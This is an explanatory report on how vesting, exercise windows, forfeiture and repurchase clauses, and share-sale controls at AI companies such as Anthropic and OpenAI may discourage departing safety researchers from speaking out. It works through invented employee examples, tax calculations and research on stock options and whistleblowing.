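# Vested equity, exercise windows and public warnings by former AI lab staff

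## What happens to stock pay when an employee leaves an AI company

Companies that build advanced AI pay their staff partly in salary and partly in equity, which can be options, shares or similar units whose value depends on the company's. When someone leaves, their equity contracts determine how much they keep, when they can sell it and sometimes what they must sign first. Several safety researchers have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and then warned the public about the technology. Others may have left and kept quiet. Whether stock pay explains any of that silence depends on whether the contract terms let the company penalize former employees financially for what they say, or only cost them money for reasons unrelated to speech.

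The sums can be very large. In November 2026 Anthropic first sold shares to the general public, at $83 each, in its initial public offering (IPO) (Anthropic, 2026). Staff held options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divided the whole pool of staff options and stock units by about 5,300 employees to get $43.9 million each. That average is rough because it ignores the roughly $5 billion that option holders would have to pay for their shares, and because a pool of outstanding awards normally includes equity that staff have yet to earn. Holdings also vary widely. Cameron reports an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which leaves nearly half the workforce at or below that amount.

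### From grant to sale

Nora, an invented researcher, joins a private AI company. On her first day she receives 48,000 stock options. Each option gives her the right to buy one share later for $3, a price fixed that day and called the strike price.

She earns her options by staying at the company. They vest at 1,000 a month over four years, with a one-year cliff. If she leaves in month eleven, she has no vested options, and at month twelve the first 12,000 vest together. Startups usually set a one-year cliff, after which the first quarter of a grant vests (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). AI companies competing for staff have shortened it. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would drop the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

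Nora leaves after 30 months, when the company values its shares at $40. She has 30,000 vested options and 18,000 unvested ones. To turn the vested options into shares, she must exercise them by paying 30,000 × $3 = $90,000, and she may also owe tax. The shares would be worth $1.2 million on paper, a gain of $1.11 million before tax. Departing employees usually have 90 days to exercise their vested options before they lapse, according to Carta's *Post-termination exercise period (PTEP)* (2023), a guide from a firm that manages share records for startups.

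Unlike a stock option, a restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. Employees don't have to buy the share, so those who leave don't need to raise money before an exercise window closes. But private companies often make an IPO one of the conditions, so a former employee can wait years for the share. OpenAI formerly granted profit participation units (PPUs), which gave staff a share of profits instead of ordinary stock. PPUs had no strike price either, but holders needed a buyer and the company's permission to sell them.

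Owners of private-company shares generally need permission to sell them. Nora now owns 30,000 shares and has $90,000 less in the bank, but she cannot sell through a broker because no exchange lists the stock. If she found a private buyer, she would probably still need the board's approval, which most startups require for transfers of common stock. Many also keep a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its investors buy the shares on the same terms. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) described both restrictions as ordinary practice. Before its listing, Anthropic (2026) warned that its bylaws made any sale without board approval void. OpenAI (2025) requires its written consent for every transfer, direct or indirect, and says that a breach may invalidate the underlying equity.

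Two ways to sell shares remain. One is a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders may sell some of their shares, often under rules the company sets. In 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees this way, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The other is an IPO, though insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. On Anthropic's first trading day, directors, officers, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares between them, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares in all and release them in stages over the following year. OpenAI is still private, and its IPO is now expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays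 IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### Six ways equity can weigh on a leaver

Nora's position contains several different pressures, and people often run them together under the name "golden handcuffs". They differ in who pulls the lever.

| Pressure | Automatic, or the company's choice? | Can it depend on what the leaver says? |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity is lost | Automatic on departure | No, unless the company dismissed the person for speaking |
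| Vested options lapse | Automatic when the window closes, but the board may extend it | The deadline cannot; an extension can |
| A forfeiture clause cancels vested equity | Either, depending on the wording | Yes, directly |
| The company buys the shares back | Usually the company's choice | Yes, if the contract leaves the company free to choose |
| The company controls access to share sales | The company's choice | Yes, by leaving someone out |
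| The leaver's own stake falls in value | Automatic, through the share price | Yes, but the company imposes nothing |

Nora's 18,000 unvested options would have been worth $666,000 after subtracting the strike price. She loses them whatever her reason for leaving, so the loss discourages leaving more than it discourages speaking out afterwards. An employee who speaks out and loses the job also loses the unvested equity, so the potential loss discourages current employees from speaking out too.

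Jacob Coxon, a researcher, accepted this loss when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left after four months, two months short of Anthropic's vesting cliff, with none of his Anthropic equity vested. Coxon presented this as a reason to believe him, saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." His case shows that an employee can resist the financial pressure to stay, but it is weak evidence about how many give in, because those who stay for the next vesting date don't announce it.

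The 90-day deadline for exercising vested options is the same for critics and admirers of the company, but the board can make exceptions. Cooley GO, a startup guide from the law firm Cooley, notes that a board can extend the deadline for one person, either because they are "leaving on good terms" or as an offer in exit negotiations. The guide doesn't connect this to speech. But a departing employee who can't raise $90,000 by the deadline needs a favour from the company, and the company can ask for a promise of silence in return.

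**Forfeiture.** A forfeiture clause cancels equity, including vested equity, if a stated event occurs. The event might be joining a competitor, breaking a promise or refusing to sign a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, faced the threat of losing his equity if he refused to sign. A forfeiture clause can explicitly tie equity to what a former employee says, and it puts everything they have earned at risk, whereas losing unvested equity takes only what they had yet to earn.

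**Repurchase.** A repurchase right lets the company buy a former employee's shares even if the owner doesn't want to sell. How much the owner loses depends on the price. If the company pays the current value of $40 a share, Nora gets $1.2 million and misses only later growth. If the contract lets the company pay what she paid, she gets her $90,000 back and loses the entire gain. When the company can decide case by case whether to use the right, the threat of repurchase also gives her a reason to stay on good terms with the company for as long as the right lasts.

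**Access to sales.** A company can leave Nora's ownership untouched and still prevent her from selling her shares. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's earlier tender offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who had joined competitors. In June 2024, the company told staff that current and former employees would take part equally. Fortune doesn't describe a penalty for criticism, but the earlier rules show that a company running its own market for shares can treat former staff differently based on their conduct. Going public removes most of this power, because shareholders can generally sell through any broker once any lock-up ends.

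A former employee who still holds shares loses money along with every other shareholder if their warning leads to an investigation or scares off investors. Nora loses $30,000 for each dollar the share price falls. This problem exists without any contract clause, so rewriting exit contracts would not remove it.

However, it is easy to overrate the risk that a public warning will lower the share price. Mills counted more than 115 million views of Coxon's resignation post, and ten weeks later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. Ordinary trading then had a more visible effect. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall that would have cost someone with Nora's stake almost $700,000. A single warning may well move the price less than a bad day of trading. The fear is more reasonable for someone who cannot sell, because they can't cash out before speaking or spread the risk.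 Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he has not escaped this pressure entirely.

### What departing staff promise

Equity gives a company leverage, and the contract terms determine what the company can get with it. Three kinds of promise appear in these disputes, sometimes in a single document.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It can cover true statements and statements based entirely on public information. A former employee who signs one and then writes that the company doesn't take safety seriously enough may have broken it without revealing anything confidential.

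A confidentiality clause is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. Under it, a former employee may call the company reckless but may not publish the internal test result that made her think so. Employees commonly sign this clause when they join, so it already binds them when they leave, whether or not they sign an exit agreement. In practice, the boundary is contested. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right when the evidence is confidential.

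A release of claims is a signed promise not to sue the employer, usually made as part of a separation agreement. The release itself doesn't stop a former employee from speaking publicly, but the same document may also contain a non-disparagement clause. An employee who signs a broad release can also give up the right to sue over past retaliation, meaning a penalty imposed on someone for making a report that the law protects.

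### Telling a regulator and telling the press

Suppose Nora knows that her company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. She could tell a government agency or a newspaper, and the legal consequences can differ completely even if she uses the same words. Whistleblower laws shield "protected disclosures", which they define by content and recipient.

A government agency that receives a former employee's warning may be able to demand documents and keep her name confidential, but it can also leave the report unaddressed for years. A newspaper can reach legislators, customers and her former colleagues within a day, though it can't compel anyone to cooperate. Confidentiality agreements often make an exception for reports to government, but much more rarely for disclosures to journalists. Coxon's warning appeared publicly on the social network X and was mostly about where the whole industry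 was heading. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. A warning like that doesn't allege lawbreaking that an agency could investigate, and a law written for reports of misconduct may not cover it.

### Five questions for any law

A statute can call itself a whistleblower law and still do little for Nora. These questions establish how much it does:

1. **Who is covered?** A law might protect current employees only, or also contractors and people who have already left. It might also apply only to certain companies or to staff in certain roles.
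2. **Which dangers count?** Some laws cover only reports that the employer broke a rule. Much of what worries safety staff breaks no rule at all, or concerns harm that has not happened yet.
3. **Is public disclosure covered?** Protection may stop at regulators and internal channels, which leaves an interview or a resignation post outside it.
4. **Does loss of equity count as retaliation?** Dismissal and demotion are the familiar penalties. For a former employee, who can suffer neither, the relevant ones are a cancelled grant, a forced buyback or exclusion from a tender offer.
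5. **Does the law void the silencing contract?** A law can forbid retaliation and leave the signed promise standing. Nora would then have a remedy if the company punished her, and might still face a lawsuit for breach of contract.

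## The standard option agreement and its 90-day exercise window

Nora's 90-day deadline comes from two documents. An equity plan sets the rules for everyone who receives stock from the company, and an option agreement applies those rules to her grant. Private companies seldom publish either one, but law firms publish templates, and companies file their plans when they list their shares. Anthropic included equity plans among the 33 exhibits to its registration statement in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

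### How long a leaver has

The standard plan of Orrick, a law firm that advises many startups, has these terms for vested options:

| How the job ends | Time left to exercise |
|---|---|
| Resignation, layoff or dismissal without cause | 3 months |
| Disability | 12 months |
| Death | 12 months |
| Dismissal for cause | None; the options expire immediately |

Orrick's summary gives the three- and twelve-month figures in square brackets because each company can substitute its own. Option agreements filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) often use the same schedule.

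An option normally lasts ten years from the grant date if the holder stays at the company. Nora resigned after 30 months, when her options had seven and a half years left, and resigning cut that to three months.

The exercise window starts on the employee's last day of work, not the day they give notice, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Three calendar months can last from 89 to 92 days, according to Carta, so a 90-day window in a contract may end on a different date from the three-month period in the tax rule it is based on.

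### Losing vested options for cause

Under an ordinary option agreement, options expire immediately if the employee is dismissed for cause. This is the agreement's harshest clause, because it takes away options the employee has fully earned. Still, Cooley's *Stock Talk* (2025), a presentation on employee equity, lists it among the usual ways an option ends.

Cause covers embezzlement, but equity plans also commonly define it to include any unauthorized use or disclosure of confidential information. A researcher who gives a journalist an internal test result fits that wording even if the result reveals a public danger, and she would need a whistleblower law to protect her. Criticism alone discloses nothing confidential, so the company would need a vaguer ground to punish it. Some plans list "disloyalty" as cause and let the committee that runs the plan define the word at its sole discretion.

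The agreement's wording determines whether a company can find cause after someone has left. In Orrick's summary, the option expires upon a termination for cause. A researcher who resigns has not been terminated by the company, so on a plain reading she keeps her three months to exercise even if it later accuses her of leaking. She is at greater risk before her last day. If she gives two weeks' notice and announces that she plans to speak out, she is still an employee, and the company could dismiss her for cause before the notice period ends.

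Some plans go further and let the company treat a resignation as a dismissal for cause if it later discovers facts that would have justified one. Some also define "detrimental activity", which can include leaks, breaches of a non-disparagement agreement and anything that would have been grounds for dismissal. If a plan cancels awards for detrimental activity, an employee can lose them without having been dismissed.

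An employee can avoid much of this risk by exercising her vested options before she resigns or speaks. The for-cause clause ends options, so it doesn't affect shares she already owns unless the contract also gives the company a repurchase right. But exercising early means she needs the money sooner, and the amount can be very large.

### The tax rule behind the three months

US tax law distinguishes two kinds of employee stock option. Exercising an incentive stock option (ISO) creates no ordinary income tax. If the holder keeps the shares long enough, the whole gain is taxed as long-term capital gain, at a top federal rate of 20% before surtaxes, compared with 37% for wages. With a nonstatutory option, the gain at exercise counts as wages that year, even if the holder hasn't sold any shares.

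Section 422 of the tax code, in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, sets the conditions for ISO treatment. The strike price must be at least the share's market value on the grant date. The holder must keep the shares for at least two years after the grant and one year after exercise. The holder must also have been employed continuously from the grant date until three months before exercising, or one year before if disabled.

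Someone who exercises on day 100 therefore loses a tax advantage. Section 422 doesn't require the company to cancel the option at that point, and its only limit on an ISO's lifespan is ten years from the grant. A company can grant an ISO with a longer exercise window from the start, according to WilmerHale's *Commonly Considered Option Program Enhancements* (2023), a guide from another law firm. A leaver who exercises within three months then gets ISO treatment, and one who exercises later pays tax as if the option were nonstatutory. When companies copy the tax deadline into their contracts, a leaver who misses it loses the whole option instead of only the tax advantage.

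The tax argument for a short window is even weaker for many highly paid staff. Section 422 limits ISO treatment to options on the first $100,000 of stock, valued at the grant date, that become exercisable each year. Suppose an engineer joins a mature company when its shares are worth $100, and 10,000 of her options vest each year. Those options cover $1 million of stock, so nine-tenths of them are nonstatutory from the start. Exercising the nonstatutory options within three months of leaving brings no ISO benefit, but they usually lapse on the same day as the ISOs.

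A company can easily write longer exercise windows into new grants, but extending the window on options that employees already hold is more complicated. Cooley GO warns that the change ends an option's ISO status. Even an offer to extend has this effect if the company leaves it open for more than 29 days, whether or not the employee accepts.

### What 20,000 options cost to keep

Omar, another invented researcher, leaves a private AI company with 20,000 vested options. His strike price is $10 and the shares are now worth $110.

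- **Price to exercise:** 20,000 × $10 = $200,000
- **Value of the shares:** 20,000 × $110 = $2.2 million
- **Gain on paper:** $2 million

In this example, he is single, earns a $300,000 salary that year and takes the standard deduction. The figures below use 2026 federal rates and exclude state tax. All his options can qualify as ISOs because they covered stock worth $200,000 at the grant date and vested over four years.

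If Omar exercises within three months, he owes no ordinary income tax on the gain. But under IRS regulations, the exercise still counts for the alternative minimum tax (AMT), a second calculation of income tax with fewer deductions and different rates. Taxpayers work out both and pay the higher amount.

1. His income for AMT purposes is $300,000 + $2,000,000 = $2.3 million. That is high enough to eliminate the AMT exemption, which would otherwise shelter $90,100.
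2. The tax is 26% of the first $244,500 and 28% of the remaining $2,055,500, for a total of about $639,000.
3. His ordinary income tax is about $68,000, so the AMT adds about $571,000.

Omar needs $771,000, nearly three-quarters of it for tax. He pays the $200,000 immediately and usually owes the tax by the following April, even though he may not be able to sell the shares.

If his company allows a longer window and he exercises after the three months have passed, the $2 million gain counts as wages. He owes about $733,000 in income tax and $47,000 in Medicare tax, or $780,000 in total, and the company must withhold most of that when he exercises. The tax bill is worse, but he can put it off until he has a buyer for the shares.

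| What Omar does | Shares stay at $110 | Shares fall to $55 | Shares become worthless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exercises within three months and holds | +$1,429,000 | +$329,000 | −$771,000 |
| Lets the options lapse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Has a longer window and exercises when he can sell | +$1,220,000 | +$553,000 | $0 |

Each figure is the value of the shares minus the exercise price and the tax due on exercise. The first row leaves out tax on a later sale, but a credit for the AMT he has already paid would cover most of it. The last row assumes his salary and tax rates are the same in the year he exercises.

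If the share price halves, exercising early still leaves Omar better off than letting the options lapse, but he has paid tax on a $2 million gain that is now $900,000. The unused part of his AMT credit may take many years to recover. Ignoring that credit, he would have done better to let the options lapse if the price fell below about $39 a share. For people who sell quickly at a lower price, Section 422 limits taxable income to the gain they actually made. This would remove Omar's AMT bill only if he sold in the same calendar year as he exercised, and he has no market to sell in.

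Employees of a listed company can sell shares to cover the cost of exercising their options. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported such a trade in November 2026 on the SEC's *Form 4* (2026), which company insiders use to disclose their dealings. He exercised 830,000 options at $1.299 each, for about $1.1 million, and sold the same number of shares that day for about $75 million, roughly seventy times the cost.

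Lower-ranking staff also gained some relief from the listing because they could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). At the $83 offer price, selling one share in ten raises $8.30 for every share held, which is well above the average strike price of $2.91 but not enough to cover the tax as well. An employee who leaves OpenAI with options has no public market for the shares and depends on a tender offer, a loan or savings.

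### How often the window is 90 days, and how many options lapse

The best figures come from Carta's records of startup equity. *Startup Employees Need More Than 90 Days to Exercise Options* (Walker, 2024) reports that 80% of the option grants that terminated in the first quarter of 2024 had the standard 90-day window and 20% had a longer one. Larger companies are no more generous. Carta found that 82% of 386 private companies worth more than $1 billion each had a median window of between 89 and 92 days.

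The 90-day norm has been slow to change. In early 2023, *The 90 Day Option Exercise Window Is Unfair to Employees* (Walker, 2023) found that it had barely changed in five years, except during heavy layoffs, when companies gave departing staff more time. By July 2025, Walker was more optimistic. *Extended exercise* (Walker, 2025) found that the share of employees with longer windows still rose and fell with layoffs, but tended to settle at a higher level after each wave.

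Startup workers let most of their vested options lapse. Carta found that they exercised only 23% before expiry in the last quarter of 2023, down from 31% a year earlier. Some of those options were worthless because the share price had fallen below the strike price, but people also give up options that would make money on paper. Dowd (2025), in *Should I exercise my vested stock options?*, found that in the last quarter of 2024 employees exercised 32.2% of vested options whose strike price was below the current share value.

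In 2022, almost 50,000 workers at the 386 large companies abandoned vested options worth more than $1.8 billion after subtracting the strike price. That comes to about $36,000 each, although Carta gives the average as more than $47,000.

These figures include employees who chose not to exercise, so they don't measure how many people lost equity because of the deadline. Walker has campaigned for longer windows, but argues in *Two Thirds of Startup Employees Do Not Exercise Their Equity* (2024) that letting options lapse is mostly the right choice. Startup shares are risky and hard to sell. Heather Doshay, a partner at the venture capital firm SignalFire, gave Dowd several reasons for the low rate, including the cost of exercising, falling valuations and companies that stay private for more than a decade. Some employees preferred to put their money into public stocks.

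The leading AI companies also differ from the typical startup on Carta. Their strike prices can be a small fraction of the share value, as at Anthropic, so departing employees probably let far fewer options lapse. But a larger gain also means a larger tax bill, and a researcher who believes the company is dangerous may be reluctant to put her savings into it. Carta's figures show that the deadline matters to ordinary startup workers, but not how many AI safety researchers have lost options to it or stayed in a job to avoid losing them.

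### Why companies keep the window short

Retention is the reason most relevant to safety staff. Some equity plans state this aim, such as SpaceX's *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan*, which begins by saying that the company seeks to "secure and retain the services" of the people who receive awards. WilmerHale treats a short exercise window as part of the same effort, because staff who could keep their options after leaving would have less reason to stay. This pressure to stay can delay a public warning by keeping its author in the job, even if the company has never considered what she might say.

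Companies also want the shares back. When an option lapses, its shares usually return to the company's pool for new grants. If former employees can hold options for years, the company may have to enlarge the pool, which dilutes existing owners. Cooley GO adds that some investors see long windows as a red flag.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a short window reduces dilution only when it leads people to give up options they would otherwise have exercised. If Omar exercises, the company has 20,000 more shares outstanding, however long his window was. Longer windows make it harder to plan the size of the option pool, but the reduction in dilution from short windows comes from departing employees who can't pay to exercise or are afraid to.

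The administrative costs are modest next to sums like Omar's. WilmerHale describes companies that have to run payroll and withhold tax for someone who left years ago, perhaps before the company changed payroll providers. They also have to keep track of former employees' addresses and may need a former employee's signature during an acquisition, which is harder to get if that person left on bad terms.

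*The Human Capitalist Series P.9*, another law firm's guide, from Perkins Coie, raises the objection that long exercise windows can be unfair to employees who stay. An employee who leaves after a year and keeps her options for ten can benefit from growth that others worked to create, without risking any money. This is a reasonable objection to giving everyone the maximum window, but a weaker one to a window that grows with length of service. Carta gives its own staff this kind of window, so someone who leaves after three years has three years to exercise.

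### The case for seven to ten years

Supporters of longer windows point out that vested options are pay the employee has already earned. Companies do not normally make departing workers return part of last year's salary, but a worker who needs $771,000 to exercise her options loses them if she cannot raise it within 90 days. Carta also argues that short windows keep people in jobs they would rather leave, where they may "rest and vest" with little motivation.

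In 2016 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz recommended longer exercise windows, and some startups then offered as many as ten years, according to Perkins Coie, which says the practice never really took hold. Pinterest, the image-sharing company, adopted a seven-year window.

A seven-year window gives a departing employee a reasonable chance of reaching a tender offer, an acquisition or an IPO before having to pay to exercise, but it doesn't guarantee one. SpaceX, founded in 2002, went public only in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ISOs must also expire within ten years of the grant, so someone who leaves six years after the grant has at most four years left to exercise them.

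Waiting more than three months to exercise means paying a higher tax rate. If the shares hold their value, Omar ends up with roughly $200,000 less than if he had exercised within three months. Many people in his position would accept that to avoid risking $771,000. With a longer window, they can still exercise in the first three months if they have the money and want the lower rate.

### When the deadline becomes leverage

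Under a 90-day window without exceptions, a critic loses no more money than someone who leaves quietly. That can change if the company decides case by case whether to extend the window. If Omar can't raise the money to exercise his options, he receives nothing without an extension. At the current share price, an extension until he can sell is worth about $1.2 million to him after tax. The company usually takes an accounting charge for granting it but pays no cash. According to WilmerHale, one advantage of keeping the standard window short is that the company can offer more time when someone leaves, in exchange for a release of claims.

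A filed *Separation and Release Agreement* has this structure. It extends the exercise period for vested ISOs "in return for your promises in this Agreement", provided that the employee signs and doesn't revoke. The company drafts the promises, which can include non-disparagement. Exit agreements are usually private, so it is hard to establish how often companies demand non-disparagement in exchange for extra time. The 29-day tax limit on offers to extend ISOs also gives companies a reason to demand a quick answer, so the employee may have to decide before she has found a lawyer or another source of money.

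A lender or a buyer might help a former employee exercise her options, but often only with the company's consent. Section 422 bars her from transferring an ISO during her lifetime, so a lender will want a claim on the shares she is about to buy. If the company requires written consent for every direct or indirect transfer, as OpenAI does, that claim may need approval too. The company can refuse without mentioning anything she has said, or take too long to reply.

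Extensions and consents matter most to people who are short of cash. An allegation of cause can hurt even someone who has the $771,000 ready, because it takes away her options. The cause provision is also the part of the standard agreement that comes closest to penalising speech, since disclosing confidential information is so often a listed ground. The company usually decides for itself whether there was cause. An employee who thinks it has used a minor disclosure as a pretext may have to sue to get her options back, and the company will treat them as expired in the meantime.

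Longer windows would remove some of this leverage. If every departing employee automatically had seven years to exercise, the company could not bargain with an extension in the third month, and far fewer people would need its consent for an emergency loan. Longer windows would not help holders of equity without a strike price, such as OpenAI's former profit participation units.

A longer window can also worsen the problem of cancellation for cause, because a clause that cancels options applies until the former employee exercises them and owns shares instead. Someone with a seven-year window may be exposed to that clause for seven years rather than 90 days. If the plan lets the company cancel options for "detrimental activity" after departure, a former employee has a reason to watch what she says until she exercises. To protect people who speak out, a plan with a long window would also need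 to limit cancellation to serious misconduct that the company established before the employee left.

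## Research on whether stock options keep employees quiet

No study seems to have tested whether AI researchers hold back criticism because their company could cancel their options. The fact that a company can punish critics this way doesn't establish that employees stay quiet because of it. The closest evidence comes from companies whose shareholders accused them of misstating their accounts.

### Option grants at companies accused of misreporting

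In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary employees more stock options, and whether those employees are then less likely to expose the misreporting. Misreporting usually makes a company look more profitable and pushes up its share price, so an employee who holds options and notices the false figures gains as long as the figures go uncorrected.

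The study examined class actions, lawsuits in which shareholders sue as a group, filed between 1996 and 2011. The sample had 784 cases at 663 companies, with 1,243 years of alleged violations in total, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). The comparison group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation.

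They measured grants to rank-and-file staff as a percentage of the company's outstanding shares. A company with 100 million shares that grants these employees options on 2 million scores 2%. Whistleblowing meant an employee taking allegations to a regulator or the media. Posner (2016), writing for the law firm Cooley, set out the main averages:

| Companies and period | Options granted to rank-and-file staff, as a share of all stock |
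|---|---:|
| Accused companies, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during it | 1.37% |
| Accused companies without one, during it | 2.44% |

The accused companies granted about 15% more options during the alleged misreporting than before it. They also granted 54% more than the comparison companies, but nearly two-thirds of that gap existed before the alleged misreporting began. Some of the gap probably exists because the kind of company that attracts shareholder lawsuits also tends to grant more options.

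Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than those with one. Existing holdings differed by a similar proportion, with staff holding options on 6.14% of the stock where nobody spoke up and 3.47% where somebody did. The 78% is a difference in grants, so it doesn't mean that options made whistleblowing 78% less likely. The grant averages can't all come from the same set of companies, because the average for all accused companies, 2.49%, is higher than the average for either subgroup.

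### Did the options cause the silence?

Shivaram Rajgopal, who co-wrote the paper, told the public that "even a small increase in stock-based incentives" can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. He and his co-authors were more careful in the paper, where they called their evidence "circumstantial" because they couldn't observe why any employee spoke up or kept quiet. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan agreed, described the evidence as "puzzling in several respects" and called for further research to rule out other explanations.

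Companies that inflate their profits might grant more stock options for reasons other than keeping employees quiet. A company that is short of cash might pay its staff in options and also have a reason to inflate its profits. A company with overvalued shares could find options a cheap way to pay people. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) tested both explanations and found that neither accounted for its results. However, it studied earnings management, meaning steps that managers and staff take to make profits look better, and not whistleblowing.

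Their main finding was that there was more earnings management at companies that had increased option pay for ordinary staff. If options encourage employees to help improve the reported numbers, some of those who stayed quiet at misreporting companies had taken part and had their own conduct to hide.

The data also cover companies rather than individual employees, and a company can grant many options without giving any to the accountant who saw the false entries. A company whose staff kept the secret completely may never have been sued, so it wouldn't be counted among the accused companies. There seems to be no direct replication on newer data, so the central finding still rests on lawsuits filed by 2011. The finding is reasonable evidence that options and silence are correlated, but much weaker evidence of how many people would have spoken up without the options.

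### Fear of forfeiture and the interest of an owner

Stock options might keep employees quiet for two different reasons. Employees may fear that the company will take their equity away, or that bad news will lower the value of the shares they keep.

Nora, the hypothetical researcher with shares worth $1.2 million, could lose her whole $1.11 million gain if her contract lets the company buy the shares back for what she paid. Without that term, a public warning costs her money only if it lowers the share price. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure of an alleged fraud. A fall of that size would cost Nora $240,000.

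The two losses differ in more than size. Nora could lose her shares to a buyback even if almost nobody read her warning, but the share price would fall only if investors took it seriously. Publishing anonymously would protect her from the buyback while the company couldn't identify her, but it wouldn't stop the price from falling. A fall in price would also hurt her silent colleagues, whereas the buyback would affect only her.

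Removing forfeiture clauses and the company's right to buy back shares at a discount addresses only former employees' fear of losing their equity. They still have an owner's financial interest in the company unless they sell their shares or otherwise reduce their stake. Letting former staff sell on equal terms may therefore help a would-be critic as much as rewriting the exit agreement.

Call and colleagues argue mostly that employees with stock options stay quiet because they gain from an inflated share price. But a whistleblower who loses her job also loses her unvested options and may have 90 days to exercise the vested ones, so fear of losing equity could produce the same pattern. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. One hint comes from an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), which, according to *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, found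 that unrestricted stock reduces whistleblowing. Fear of forfeiture probably doesn't explain that result, because holders of unrestricted stock are free to keep or sell it.

In theory, owning stock could also encourage people to speak. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that executives with stock should be more willing to report a fraud, because long-term shareholders want it stopped before it grows. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this among ordinary staff. Their results didn't change when they counted employees as investors at companies where the average employee held more than $6,699 in options.

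### What happens when speaking up costs less

Better evidence on cause comes from research unrelated to stock. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits in the United States. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly for a worker but don't make a workplace more dangerous. If fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, complaints should rise when benefits do.

Workers filed more safety complaints about their workplaces with the regulator, which then recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were probably not mostly frivolous. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls.

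Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a cut in benefits, when North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance after the Great Recession. The selectivity of sexual harassment charges then rose by more than 30%, meaning that workers became more reluctant to file and held out for stronger cases. The two studies cover different complaints and opposite changes in benefits, and together they make a fairly convincing case that the expected cost of retaliation keeps people quiet.

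This supports fear of forfeiture as an explanation more than it supports an owner's interest in the company, because unemployment benefits soften a penalty the employer imposes but don't affect its share price. It is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for AI staff. A few months of benefits may matter a great deal to someone living on her wages, but a researcher who could find another well-paid job within weeks may worry little about dismissal and still fear losing a million dollars in vested equity.

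### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that neither management nor the board revealed, slightly more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

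Many of these employees suffered for speaking out. In 37% of the 27 employee cases, by the paper's detailed count, the whistleblower concealed their identity (the introduction gives 45%). Of those who gave their names, 82%, or only about 14 people, said they had lost their job, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. These people had also decided that speaking was worth the risk, and the paper points out that those who stayed silent may have expected worse consequences.

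Money can also encourage employees to speak up. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays for so much. One study found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after controlling for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was, but it could have other causes. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides stronger evidence. It found that whistleblowers filed more lawsuits under the same law after appeals-court decisions made doing so more lucrative.

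Legal protection for jobs was less visibly successful. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud at listed companies, yet the share of fraud cases that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues had only a couple of years of data after the change, and other groups became more active in exposing fraud at the same time. One of their explanations is that keeping a job does little to help an employee whose colleagues shun her and whose career has stalled.

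### Options delay departures

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The option to quit*, found that fewer employees leave in the years after a company makes a large option grant to staff across the business. To test whether the options caused this, they used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, and the results were consistent with a causal effect.

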